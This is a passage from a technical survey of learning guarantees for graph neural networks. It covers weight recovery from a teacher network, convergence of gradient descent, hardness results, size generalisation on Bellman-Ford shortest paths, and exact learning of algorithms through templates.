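$$\mathbb E\big[y\,(mm^\top-I)\big]=\frac{1}{K\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{w_j^*w_j^{*\top}}{\|w_j^*\|}.$$

The columns of this matrix span the same space as the teacher's weight vectors, so the search shrinks from $d$ dimensions to $K$. A higher-order average then gives the direction of each weight vector, and the first-order average gives its length.

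As printed, the method uses a third-order average to separate the weight vectors, which does not work for ReLU. The $|z|/2$ part of ReLU again contributes nothing to an odd-order average, so the third-order average depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. The guarantee for ReLU therefore needs a correction, and using a fourth-order average would probably work because it contains the individual directions.

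From a good start, gradient descent with momentum converges linearly to the teacher's weights. Momentum means that each step also continues part of the previous one, and it reduces the number of steps from order $K$ to order $\sqrt K$. If the labels contain no noise, the theorem promises a relative error of $\varepsilon$ once the number of labelled nodes is at least

$$C\,\kappa^9\gamma^2(1+\delta^2)\,\sigma_1^4\,K^8\,d\,\log N\,\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

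Here $\delta$ is the largest degree, $\sigma_1\le1$ is the largest singular value of the aggregation matrix, and $\kappa$ is the condition number of $W^*$, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Like $\kappa$, $\gamma$ depends only on the singular values of $W^*$. The dependence on $d$ cannot be improved, since there are $Kd$ unknown weights, but the other factors are large. For two weight vectors of equal length, $\kappa$ is 1 if they are perpendicular and about 11 if the angle between them is 10 degrees, which makes $\kappa^9$ about three billion.

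In experiments, far fewer labels were enough. With $K=5$, $d=60$ and $\delta=2$, the factors $(1+\delta^2)K^8d$ alone come to 117 million, but the error dropped sharply once there were more than $Kd=300$ labels. However, Zhang and colleagues started these runs at random points within 50% of the true weights, so they tested only the gradient descent. The target networks were also easy cases, because a random 60-by-5 Gaussian matrix typically has a condition number of about 2.

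When each label is 0 or 1, the activation is the sigmoid and the teacher outputs the probability that the label is 1. Training then converges to a point near the teacher's weights, at a distance that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of labels.

### Ordinary gradient descent from a random start

Awasthi, Das and Gollapudi (2021), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent on Graph Neural Networks*, draw the initial weights from a Gaussian distribution instead of computing them, and they don't need an approximate gradient. They use sum aggregation and unit-length weight vectors for the teacher. The output is a vector with one entry per hidden unit, and each entry is the sum of that unit's values over all nodes. Because each unit's output is given separately, the problem splits into $K$ problems, each with one unknown weight vector.

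Because Gaussian features have no preferred direction, the expected loss for one unit depends only on the length of $w$ and its angle to $w^*$. Every iterate therefore has the form $\alpha_tw^*+\beta_tw^\perp$, where $w^\perp$ is a fixed direction at right angles to $w^*$, and one only has to follow two numbers. Awasthi and colleagues show that a short first phase takes these numbers out of a region where the gradient may be too small. After that, until the weights are close enough to the teacher's, the loss $L$ satisfies

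$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\mu L$$

for some $\mu>0$. This condition rules out flat places where the loss is still large, so each step reduces the loss by at least a constant factor.

If the largest degree $\delta$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$ on graphs with $n$ nodes, the expected loss falls to $\varepsilon^2$ or below after

$$T\ \ge\ c\,\frac{n^4K^2(\delta+1)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{nK}{\varepsilon}$$

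steps. This is polynomial but enormous. For 100 nodes, ten units, degree 3 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about $4\times10^{13}$ even without the constant. The theorem gives no sample size, because it assumes the exact gradient of the expected loss.

To handle more than one layer, Awasthi and colleagues remove the nonlinearity. Their deep linear network uses the same two matrices in every layer, and gradient descent reaches error $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. *Optimization of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proves linear convergence to the lowest possible training loss for linearised networks, without assuming a teacher. *Restating the Proof of Linear Convergence for Linear GNNs* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) found and corrected an error in that proof without changing the main result.

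Later work on linear networks includes *Convergence of gradient based training for linear Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which studies gradient descent for predicting numbers at nodes and notes that the convergence of training for graph networks remains little explored. Training a linear network is still a non-convex problem because the weight matrices of different layers multiply one another. But the network can compute only linear functions of the features, so these results do not extend to the nonlinear targets that make learning hard.

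### Very wide networks and the tangent kernel

Another line of work makes the student much wider than any teacher. It studies the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a change of weights that alters the output on one graph also alters it on another:

$$H(G,G')=\Big\langle\frac{\partial F_w(G)}{\partial w},\frac{\partial F_w(G')}{\partial w}\Big\rangle.$$

Let $u$ be the vector of predictions on the training graphs, $y$ the vector of labels, and $H$ the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training graphs. Under gradient descent with very small steps on half the summed squared error, the predictions follow

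$$\frac{du}{dt}=-H(u-y).$$

In a very wide network with suitable scaling, each weight moves so little that $H$ stays almost constant. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is $\lambda>0$, the training error $\|u-y\|$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Lecture notes from the University of Washington derive global convergence from the condition that $H$ has full rank.

For a wide one-layer network with a sum readout and fixed output weights of $\pm1$, the kernel has a simple formula. With Gaussian initial weights and the usual scaling, it is

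$$H(G,G')=\sum_{v\in G}\sum_{u\in G'}(m_v\cdot m_u)\,\frac{\pi-\theta_{vu}}{2\pi},$$

where $\theta_{vu}$ is the angle between $m_v$ and $m_u$. The fraction is the probability that a random unit is active at both nodes. If all features are 1, the six-node cycle and the two triangles have identical rows in $H$. The matrix is then singular, and training cannot fit different labels for them.

Du and colleagues (2019) extended this analysis to graphs. According to Zhang and colleagues, their theorem covers infinitely wide networks on regression problems, and bounds the difference between training and test error by a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. It does not show that training recovers a teacher's weights. Awasthi and colleagues object that a network in this regime behaves like a regression with fixed features, which is far from how gradient descent behaves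 in realistic settings.

### Why the lower bounds do not contradict these theorems

| Result | Student and teacher | Start | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one layer, valid for one hidden unit | correct signs | Gaussian features, noisy labels | weights, up to statistical error |
| Zhang and colleagues | one layer, independent weight vectors, equal output weights | computed from averages | Gaussian features, labels proportional to $K^8d$ | weights |
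| Awasthi and colleagues | one layer, each unit's output visible | random | Gaussian features, exact averages | small expected loss |
| Du and colleagues | infinitely wide student | random | finite training set | small gap between training and test error |

A difference in the teachers must explain why the second hardness theorem by Kiani and colleagues doesn't rule out the recovery theorems. The hardness theorem also concerns one message-passing layer with Gaussian features, and its lower bound covers algorithms that use the labels only through correlational queries, as all three recovery algorithms do, including the computed start.

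The hard teachers have $2k$ units in a hidden plane, with evenly spaced directions and alternating output weights. For $k\ge2$, the correlation between label and features is zero, because

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2k}(-1)^j\Big(\cos\frac{\pi j}{k},\ \sin\frac{\pi j}{k}\Big)=(0,0).$$

For $k=2$, for example, the sum is $-(0,1)+(-1,0)-(0,-1)+(1,0)$. In the earlier notation, $W^*a^*=0$. The second-order average also vanishes for larger $k$.

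In the networks that Awasthi and colleagues consider, we observe each unit's output, and its correlation with the features is proportional to $w_j^*$. This correlation alone gives the direction of $w_j^*$, and no other unit can cancel it. With the hard teachers, we observe only a signed sum of the units' outputs.

Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions that each exclude the hard teachers. The first is that the output weights are equal and positive, which prevents cancellation in the second-order average. The second is that the weight vectors are linearly independent, which would prevent cancellation even if the output weights had mixed signs. The hard teachers have $2k$ weight vectors in a plane, and these cannot be independent if $k\ge2$. The smallest singular value of the matrix they form is then 0, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for any finite sample.

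As stated, the conditions of Li and colleagues' theorem do not exclude the hard teachers. On graphs whose nodes all have the same degree, means and sums differ only by a constant factor, so these teachers fit the model after rescaling. For a typical random initialization, no quantity in the conditions grows exponentially with $d$ or $k$. The theorem would therefore give an efficient correlational algorithm for the hard teachers, contradicting the lower bound.

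Kiani and colleagues say that both algorithms are efficient only if quantities such as the condition number or the norm of the weights are bounded. A bound on the condition number excludes the hard teachers, but a bound on the norm does not, because their weights are of moderate size. The conflict is resolved because the theorem by Li and colleagues fails when there are several hidden units. When $W^*a^*=0$, the expected update becomes $W\leftarrow W-\alpha Waa^\top$, so the student's weight vectors remain combinations of their starting values. With $d=100$ and $k=10$, these starting values are 20 random vectors in 100 dimensions, and almost surely none of their nonzero combinations lies in the hidden plane.

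Requiring $W^*a^*\ne0$ would not fix the theorem, since it would add only one direction to those the student can reach. With one hidden unit there is no conflict, because $W^*a^*$ is then $a^*w^*$, which is zero only if the teacher always outputs 0.

Very wide networks can fit the hard labels but predict them poorly on new inputs. If such a network's initial output is zero, its prediction after training on $m$ examples is a combination of $m$ functions $H(G_i,\cdot)$, which do not depend on the labels. Suppose the family contains $M$ targets, scaled to mean square 1, with correlations of at most $10^{-10}$ between them. Then, on average over the targets, $m$ fixed functions can capture at most a fraction $m/M+m\cdot10^{-10}$ of a target's mean square. With a million examples and a trillion targets, this is about 0.01%.

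Teachers with random weights are easier to learn, at least for ordinary networks. Kiani and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Daniely and colleagues that ReLU networks of constant depth with random weights can be learned in time polynomial in the size of the network, for any fixed error. The hard teachers depend on an exact cancellation that random weights are very unlikely to produce. But the weights of a function that describes real molecules or social networks may not look random either, and none of these theorems gives a way to check its assumptions about the teacher from data.

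## Learning an algorithm that stays correct on larger graphs

A network that has recovered its teacher's weights is correct on graphs of every size. For most tasks, no theorem guarantees that training will recover such weights, and the usual evidence that training worked is a low test error. But if the training and test graphs all have at most 20 nodes, zero test error does not limit the error on a graph with 1,000 nodes.

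Size generalisation means staying accurate on graphs larger than those in the training set. Yehudai and colleagues study it in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), using one distribution of small graphs for training and another of large graphs for testing. They show that size generalisation can fail even for counting edges, which a one-layer network can do on graphs of any size. If the training graphs are not diverse enough, then with probability 1 over the random initial weights, training ends at a solution that is wrong on other graphs.

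To see how this happens, let all features be 1 and leave out the nonlinearity. A one-layer network with sums then computes

$$F(G)=w_1|V|+2w_2|E|,$$

because adding up the degrees counts every edge twice. Suppose every training graph, large or small, has four times as many nodes as edges. All examples then give the same equation, $4w_1+2w_2=1$, which has many solutions:

| Solution | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output for the complete graph on ten nodes |
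|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 0 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 |

Gradient descent changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the fixed ratio 2 to 1, so it reaches the edge-count solution only from starting points on one line. The usual penalties on large weights do not help, since they favour the other two solutions. Adding one training graph with a different ratio of nodes to edges would determine both weights.

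### Matching the network to the algorithm

One can also choose an architecture whose layers resemble the steps of a known algorithm. Xu, Li and colleagues made this idea precise in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) under the name algorithmic alignment. A network aligns with an algorithm if it can carry out the algorithm with a few modules, each of which has an easy function to learn. In a message-passing network, the modules are the small feed-forward networks inside the layers. In Jegelka's version of the definition, a network with $M$ modules aligns with a target, given $N$ examples, if

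$$M\cdot\max_i C(f_i,\varepsilon,\delta)\le N,$$

where $C(f_i,\varepsilon,\delta)$ is the sample complexity of the function $f_i$ that module $i$ has to learn. Under simplifying assumptions, better alignment reduces the number of examples that the whole network needs.

The standard example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the lengths of the shortest paths from a source node in a graph whose edges have lengths, or weights. The source starts with the value 0 and every other node with a large number $\beta$, which stands for "not reached yet". Each step then updates all nodes at once by

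$$x_v\leftarrow\min\big\{x_u+w(u,v):u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}\big\},\qquad w(v,v)=0.$$

On the path $s$–$a$–$b$–$c$ with edge weights 2, 3 and 4, source $s$ and $\beta=100$, two steps give:

| Node | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| $b$ | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| $c$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the second step, $b$ takes the smallest of its own value of 100, $2+3=5$ through $a$, and $100+4=104$ through $c$. Node $c$ is three edges from the source, so it gets its distance of 9 only in the third step. After $K$ steps, each node has the length of the shortest path from the source with at most $K$ edges.

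In a message-passing layer that aggregates with the minimum, the module that processes each neighbour only has to learn to add two numbers, $x_u$ and $w(u,v)$, because the architecture already includes the minimum and the repetition. A plain feed-forward network would have to learn all three from examples.

The theorem on alignment is a PAC-learning result, so it bounds the error only on the distribution the training examples came from. A module that has learned to add numbers up to 10 may add 90 and 70 incorrectly. Alignment makes it plausible, but not guaranteed, that a network will work on larger graphs.

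### A guarantee for every input

Wittig and colleagues replace the average over a distribution with a bound on the error for every input. An input $x$ here is a graph together with one of its nodes. They assume some distance $d$ between inputs, and they call a function $f$ Lipschitz with constant $B$ if

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le B\,d(x,y)\quad\text{for all inputs }x\text{ and }y.$$

A set of training inputs is an $r$-cover if every possible input lies within distance $r$ of one of them. The covering number $\mathcal N(r)$ is the size of the smallest $r$-cover.

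Let the target $f^*$ have a Lipschitz constant of at most $B^*$. The exact constant of a network is usually hard to compute, so Wittig and colleagues use an upper bound $B_w$ that can be read off the weights. They call it a certificate. For a feed-forward network with ReLUs, the product of the norms of the weight matrices is one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|f_w(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+\eta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(B_w-B^*),$$

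so a network pays a penalty only if its certificate exceeds the known limit for the target.

For a desired error $\varepsilon<1$, the theorem's training set is a smallest possible $r$-cover with $r=\varepsilon/(6(1+B^*))$. If training brings the loss below both $\varepsilon/(3\mathcal N(r))$ and $\varepsilon\eta/(6(1+B^*))$, the network's error is less than $\varepsilon$ on every input.

For the proof, take any input $x$ and the nearest training input $x_i$. By the triangle inequality,

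$$|f_w(x)-f^*(x)|\le|f_w(x)-f_w(x_i)|+|f_w(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+|f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|.$$

The first term is at most $B_wr$, and the small loss keeps $B_w$ below or close to $B^*$. The second term is the error on a training input. The loss contains only the average of these errors, and a single error can be up to $n$ times the average, so the required loss shrinks as the training set grows. The third term is at most $B^*r$.

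For example, with $B^*=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the radius $r$ is 1/120. If 1,000 training inputs form a cover, the loss has to fall below 1/30,000 and below $\eta/120$. The three terms are then at most 0.0084, 0.0333 and 0.0083, which add up to 0.05.

The theorem also assumes that networks can approximate the target arbitrarily well with certificates at most $B^*$. This is stronger than ordinary approximation, because a certificate can exceed the true constant. For example, the function $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ has constant 1, but the network's two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the certificate is 2. Here we can set $B^*=2$ and use a finer cover. For other targets, the certificate may have to grow as the approximation improves, and a second version of the theorem then requires more training examples.

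### How a small graph can stand in for a large one

There are infinitely many graphs, so a finite cover exists only if many large graphs are close to small ones under the chosen distance. Wittig and colleagues use distances that, like the Tree Mover's Distance, compare trees made by unrolling each node's surroundings. Their trees have as many levels as the network has layers. A node in a six-node cycle has the same tree as a node in a cycle of six million, so their distance is 0.

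High degrees are the main obstacle, and the aggregation determines how to deal with them. Because a maximum or minimum ignores repetitions, a hub with ten identical neighbours is equivalent to one with ten million. A mean depends only on proportions, so the distance measures how much one has to move to turn one distribution of neighbours into another. Wittig and colleagues prove that covering numbers are finite, and that the networks are Lipschitz with constants independent of the graph's size, for three aggregations:

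- the mean
- the maximum or minimum
- the sum divided by the number of nodes in the whole graph.

The proof requires bounded node features and edge weights, graphs without isolated nodes, and Lipschitz update functions. It does not cover aggregation by ordinary sums.

For any fixed $K$, the $K$-step Bellman–Ford distance satisfies the conditions if edge weights are bounded, because a network with $K$ layers and minimum aggregation computes it exactly. Other problems reduce to it, including the knapsack problem, which is to choose items of the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In the corresponding graph, each edge represents taking or leaving an item, and the shortest path gives the best choice. The edges for taking an item have negative weights, which the theorem excludes, but adding a large enough constant to every edge weight removes them. This doesn't change which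 path is shortest, because all complete paths have the same number of edges. The network needs about one layer per item, so the guarantee extends to larger weight limits but not to more items.

A finite cover can still be far too large to use. One example is a single layer with minimum aggregation, equal node features, edge weights between 1 and 11, and $r=0.05$. If the range of weights is divided into 100 equal intervals, a node may have edges in any non-empty selection of them. Covering every selection takes $2^{100}-1$ training inputs, more than $10^{30}$. With $B^*=1$, training on all of them would only guarantee an error below 0.6.

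The theorem proves that a suitable training set exists but does not construct it. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that finding it may require computationally intensive calculations of distances between graphs.

### Shortest paths and spanning trees without a marked node

A standard message-passing network can't compute shortest-path distances unless the input identifies the source. Wittig and colleagues prove this with two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, joined by an edge of weight 5 between nodes 3 and 4. Edges 1–2 and 5–6 have weight 3, and the other four have weight 1. From node 1, the shortest path to node 2 goes through node 3 and has length 2, while the shortest path to node 5 has length 7. Without a mark on node 1, nodes 2 and 5 have the same colour in every round of colour refinement, so the network gives both the same output, which is off by at least 2.5 for one of them.

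Marking the source removes this obstacle, because the colours then determine all distances from the source. In Bellman–Ford, the starting values 0 and $\beta$ already mark the source.

Spanning trees need more. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all nodes without forming a cycle, and the task is to find the lowest total weight. Compare the two triangles with the cycle 1–2–4–6–5–3 plus an edge between 3 and 4, where edge 3–4 again has weight 5, edges 1–2 and 5–6 have weight 3, and the rest have weight 1. Colour refinement cannot separate the two graphs, even when it takes the edge weights into account. To find the lowest cost, add the edges in order of weight and count the connected components:

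| Edges added so far | Components, two triangles | Components, cycle with extra edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Weight 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Merging two components uses one edge of the current weight. The triangles need four edges of weight 1 and one of weight 5, for a total weight of 9, and the cycle needs four of weight 1 and one of weight 3, for a total of 7.

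Marking a single node separates these two graphs, but it does not always help. If we add a seventh node to each graph, join it to all the others by edges of weight 10 and mark it, the two graphs again get the same colours, although their costs are now 19 and 17. (Wittig and colleagues give a 14-node example of this. The printed version marks a node for which the colours differ, but the example works if either of its two hubs is marked instead.) The earlier method of marking each node in turn and combining the runs is enough, because the combined colours determine the number of components at every weight, and therefore the cost.

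These positive results hold only for a fixed number of nodes. The paper's abstract lists spanning trees among the algorithms that networks can learn for inputs of arbitrary size, but the general theorem cannot establish this for the cost of a spanning tree. If finitely many training inputs cover all inputs, every value of the target lies within $B^*r$ of one of finitely many values, so the target must be bounded. The cost of a spanning tree is unbounded, since a path with $n$ edges of weight 1 has cost $n$. The same argument rules out full shortest-path distances, leaving only distances for a fixed number of steps.

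### Node degree: easy to represent, outside the theorem

The simplest target to which the theorem does not apply is the degree of a node, which one layer with sum aggregation computes exactly. Wittig and colleagues consider complete graphs, in which degrees grow without limit, and prove that no choice of distance makes the theorem apply. If the degree has Lipschitz constant $B$, two nodes whose degrees differ by $q$ are at least $q/B$ apart. Complete graphs with sufficiently different degrees therefore give infinitely many inputs that are all far from one another, so no finite set covers them.

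The theorem gives sufficient conditions for learning, so a target that violates them, such as the degree, may still be learnable. For example, the earlier network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m_v)$ learns the degree from a single training node. It succeeds because its small architecture rules out almost every function except the target. A covering argument does not take this restriction into account.

### Two steps of Bellman–Ford from three paths

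For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues do give an explicit training set, and it is tiny. To teach $K$ steps, they use $K+1$ paths with $K$ edges each. On each path, one quantity equals a large number $x$: either the starting value of the first node or the weight of one edge. The first node's value and the edge weights are otherwise 0, and the remaining nodes start at $\beta$. For $K=2$ there are three paths:

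| Path | Starting value of first node | First edge | Second edge | Label of last node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 | 0 | $x$ |
| 2 | 0 | $x$ | 0 | $x$ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | $x$ | $x$ |

To see why these are enough, suppose that the network has no negative weights and no constant terms. All numbers inside it are then non-negative, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the value that travels along a path with starting value $z_0$ and edge weights $z_1$ and $z_2$ is

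$$\gamma_0z_0+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2,$$

where each $\gamma_k$ is a product of network weights. Each training path isolates one of the three factors, and fitting its label forces that factor to be 1. The value is then the length of the path, on any graph. In the earlier example, the value that reaches $b$ from $s$ is $0+2+3=5$. As each layer takes the minimum over neighbours, the output is the length of the shortest path with at most two edges.

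The penalty has to drive negative weights and constant terms towards 0. It is a weighted sum of absolute values, in which each weight matrix counts once for every quantity $z_k$ that passes through it. If each feed-forward network inside the layers has $m$ layers, the penalty for a correct network is at least $L=mK(K+3)$, so the lowest possible loss is $\eta L$ rather than 0.

The theorem covers networks with exactly $K$ message-passing layers that aggregate a single number per node. Suppose the $N$ training examples include the $K+1$ paths, and

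$$\eta\ge2K\,e^{mK(K+3)},\qquad x\ge4mKN\eta.$$

If the loss is within $\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$ of its minimum, then for every node of every graph with non-negative edge weights, the output differs from the true $K$-step distance $x_v$ by at most $\varepsilon(x_v+1)$. Edge weights need no upper limit here, because the allowed error grows with the distance.

The weak point is the size of the constants. For $K=2$ and $m=2$, $\eta$ must be at least 1.9 billion and $x$ at least 93 billion, which makes the minimum loss about 39 billion. Training has to come within ½ of that minimum, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 4,096 apart. For $K=3$, the required $\eta$ is above $10^{16}$.

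This requirement comes mostly from the constant terms. Wittig and colleagues prove a similar theorem without those terms that has no exponential condition on $\eta$. They also sketch a way to keep the constant terms by including every training path at two scales.

The restriction to one aggregated number is harder to remove. With two numbers, a layer takes the minimum of each separately, so the two minimums can come from different neighbours. If one neighbour sends (0, 5) and another sends (5, 0), the minimum is (0, 0). An update that adds the two entries would give 5 for either neighbour alone but 0 for both, which is shorter than any real path. The training paths contain no alternative routes, so training on them cannot expose this error. Wittig and colleagues conjecture that adding one training graph with several equally long routes to the same nodes would be enough.

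### An earlier guarantee that counts weights

This theorem builds on *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proved the first guarantee of this kind. The paper starts with a one-layer network that has five parameters and needs no penalty. If the network's error is below $\varepsilon/20$ at every node of eight particular paths with one or two edges, it carries out a Bellman–Ford step on every graph, up to a relative error of $\varepsilon$ plus an absolute error of $\varepsilon$.

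Larger networks can fit the training graphs with wrong solutions, and Nerem and colleagues exclude these by adding a penalty of $\eta$ to the loss for every non-zero weight. A network with $\ell$ message-passing layers needs at least $m\ell+mK+K$ non-zero weights to fit their training set, and a correct implementation of Bellman–Ford needs no more. A network whose loss is near the minimum therefore has only this many non-zero weights, and they must have nearly the right values.

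| | Nerem and colleagues | Wittig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | number of non-zero weights | weighted sum of absolute values |
| Training graphs for $K=2$ | at least 13 | 3 |
| Message-passing layers | $K$ or more | exactly $K$ |
| Numbers aggregated per node | any | one |
| Size of $\eta$ | less than $1/(2M(m\ell+mK+K))$ | at least $2Ke^{mK(K+3)}$ |
| Error at distance $x_v$ | $M\varepsilon x_v$ | $\varepsilon(x_v+1)$ |

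$M$ is the number of training nodes that the algorithm has reached at the start.

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of non-zero weights. Reducing a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves that number the same, so the penalty's gradient is 0. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues therefore penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, but their theorem does not apply directly to this penalty. The penalty used by Wittig and colleagues has a useful gradient, so training can minimise the same loss that appears in their theorem.

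### Tests on graphs with up to 1,024 nodes

Wittig and colleagues trained a two-layer network on short paths to carry out two steps of Bellman–Ford and tested it on random graphs with edge weights between 1 and 100. They measured error by averaging $|\hat x_v-x_v|/(x_v+1)$ over nodes, where $\hat x_v$ is the predicted value and $x_v$ is the correct one.

| Test graphs | Nodes | Source marked | Source not marked |
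|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree 6.4 | 64 | 0.0035 | 0.9725 |
| Average degree 6.4 | 1,024 | 0.0030 | 0.9948 |
| Edge probability 0.1 | 64 | 0.0034 | 0.9725 |
| Edge probability 0.1 | 1,024 | 0.0038 | 0.9645 |

The error hardly changes as the graphs grow when the source is marked. A network trained without the mark scores about the same as one that answers 0 everywhere, because distances are mostly much larger than 1. It also failed on its training paths, where its loss stayed at 28.5, compared with 2.1 for the network with the mark. As the theory predicts, the network without the mark lacks the expressive power for this task, so more training would not have helped.

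The number of layers also mattered. On a mixed collection of 64-node graphs, the same two-layer architecture had an error of 1.54 when it had to predict three steps, while a three-layer network had an error of 0.0075. Applying the trained two-step network twice, to predict four steps, gave an error of 0.0040. On two real citation networks, the errors for two steps were about 0.008.

The special penalty helped, but less than its role in the proof might suggest. On the mixed collection with 1,024 nodes, the average score was 0.0033 with the special penalty, 0.0056 with the plain sum of absolute weights and 0.037 with the sum of squares. Scores with the sum of squares also varied widely between runs. Nerem and colleagues had compared the plain sum with no penalty on a test set of cycles, complete graphs and dense random graphs, where the error was 0.006 with the plain sum and 0.288 without it.

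The difference also grows with repetition. On sparse random graphs with 1,000 nodes, Nerem and colleagues ran their two-step networks once, and then three times in a row to get six steps:

| | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| With penalty | 0.0035 | 0.0041 |
| Without penalty | 0.0183 | 0.0951 |

Six steps are still few compared with the 1,000 needed for a shortest path with 1,000 edges, which would take 500 applications of a two-step network. If each application overestimated the distances computed so far by 0.35%, the final distance would include the first edges of the path at almost six times their actual length.

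The low errors found by Wittig and colleagues do not follow from their theorem, because their networks did not satisfy its conditions. The experiments used $\eta=0.1$ and $x=50$, while the theorem requires 1.9 billion and 93 billion, and the first layer aggregated 16 numbers instead of one. These values of $\eta$ and $x$ would satisfy the theorem for networks without constant terms if the training set had at most 31 examples. The trained networks had constant terms, but these and most of the other weights went to 0 during training. This suggests the proof describes roughly the right mechanism but requires much larger values of $\eta$ and $x$ than necessary.

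Neither paper proves that gradient descent brings the loss close enough to its minimum, and Wittig and colleagues name this as an open problem. In both theorems on Bellman–Ford, however, the minimum is known, so one can check whether the guarantee applies to a trained network by computing its loss. Nerem and colleagues report that their penalised network passed this check. The theorems don't provide a way to train a better network if one fails.

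## Learning to execute an algorithm without error

A network that executes an algorithm uses the output of each step as the input of the next, so one wrong value can make later values wrong too. Suppose a network updates a node correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. Ten steps on a graph with 100 nodes take 1,000 updates, and the chance that all of them are correct is about 37%. With 10,000 updates, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

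Digital computers avoid this problem by rounding. If the correct value is 1 and a component produces 0.8, rounding restores the 1, and the next step starts with no error. Errors below ½ therefore don't accumulate, however many steps follow. Researchers at the University of Waterloo have used this idea to prove that networks trained by gradient descent can execute algorithms exactly.

### The case for exact learning

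György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that exact learning should be the goal wherever a system has to reason deductively or run an algorithm. Exact learning means learning a rule that makes no error on any valid input. If $y(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$, the quantity to minimise is the worst case,

$$\sup_x\ \ell\big(f(x),y(x)\big),$$

instead of the average loss over a distribution.

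A model can have a tiny average loss and still have learned the wrong rule. For two 32-bit numbers, the rules "the first is at least as large as the second" and "the first is larger" disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for one random pair in 4.3 billion. For PAC learning they are practically the same rule. György and colleagues prove that any learner given fewer than about 2.1 billion random examples fails to identify at least one of the two rules with probability at least ¼.

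The fact that the target is always "at least as large" does not help an ordinary feed-forward network. Swapping the two numbers and flipping every label turns this rule into "strictly larger". With the usual random initialisation, gradient descent treats all input positions alike and both labels alike, so it is equally likely to end at either rule until the training data include a pair of equal numbers.

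Well-chosen examples can replace billions of random ones. György and colleagues show that a learner that always picks the boundary with the largest margin can learn any linear rule on $d$ bits, including both comparison rules, from some set of at most $2d+2$ examples. For two 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples. But choosing them requires already knowing the rule, and the same examples would probably not teach a neural network.

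Training a model on the intermediate steps also helps. György and colleagues trained a transformer on logic puzzles with every deduction written out. It solved all test puzzles of the kind it was trained on and 99.9% of those from a different generator.

They also respond to several objections. Existing methods keep improving and may become reliable enough without a new goal, to which they reply that even rare mistakes are unacceptable if one of them could be catastrophic. Exactness is hard to verify, since comparing two $m$-bit numbers might require testing all $2^{2m}$ inputs. They reply that a goal can guide research even where nobody can confirm that a system has reached it. Formal systems already reason without error, but only on inputs in symbolic form, and György and colleagues want systems that take natural language. (The failures they cite are those of language models from 2025 and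 earlier, so they say little about current models. The theorems do not depend on them.)

The objection about formal systems is strongest for graph algorithms, whose inputs are already symbolic. Anyone who needs shortest paths can run Bellman–Ford. Exact learning is interesting here for its theory. The Waterloo results cover the training itself, unlike the guarantees based on a small loss on a few paths.

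### An algorithm as a list of templates

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) introduced the method, which breaks an algorithm into small local rules and trains a feed-forward network on them. For adding two 10-bit numbers, 40 training examples cover all $4^{10}$ inputs, about a million. Longer numbers need a larger network and new training, and a whole graph would have to fit into the input vector. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues avoid this by running one trained rule at every node.

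Each node's state is a vector of bits, split into a computation part, which stays at the node, and a message part, which goes to the neighbours. The bits are also divided into small groups called blocks. A template consists of a condition on one block and an output for the whole vector. In each iteration, all templates whose conditions hold apply at once, and a bit of the new state is 1 if at least one of them writes a 1 there. All other bits become 0, so a template is needed even to keep a value unchanged.

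The paper's example has two connected nodes that each hold one bit and have to compute the logical AND of the two. A state consists of a two-bit local ID, the node's own bit, the result, and two message slots. Three templates are enough:

| Template | Condition | ID | Bit | Result | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID is 10, bit is 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | ID is 01, bit is 1 | 01 | 1 | 0 | 01 |
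| C | both slots are 1 | 00 | 0 | 1 | 00 |

Suppose both nodes hold a 1. In the first iteration, template A applies at the first node and B at the second, so each node writes a 1 into its own slot. The nodes then exchange messages by adding up their slots, and both end up with 11. In the second iteration, C also applies and sets the result to 1 at both nodes. After that nothing changes. If the second node holds a 0 instead, its slot stays empty, C never applies and the result stays 0.

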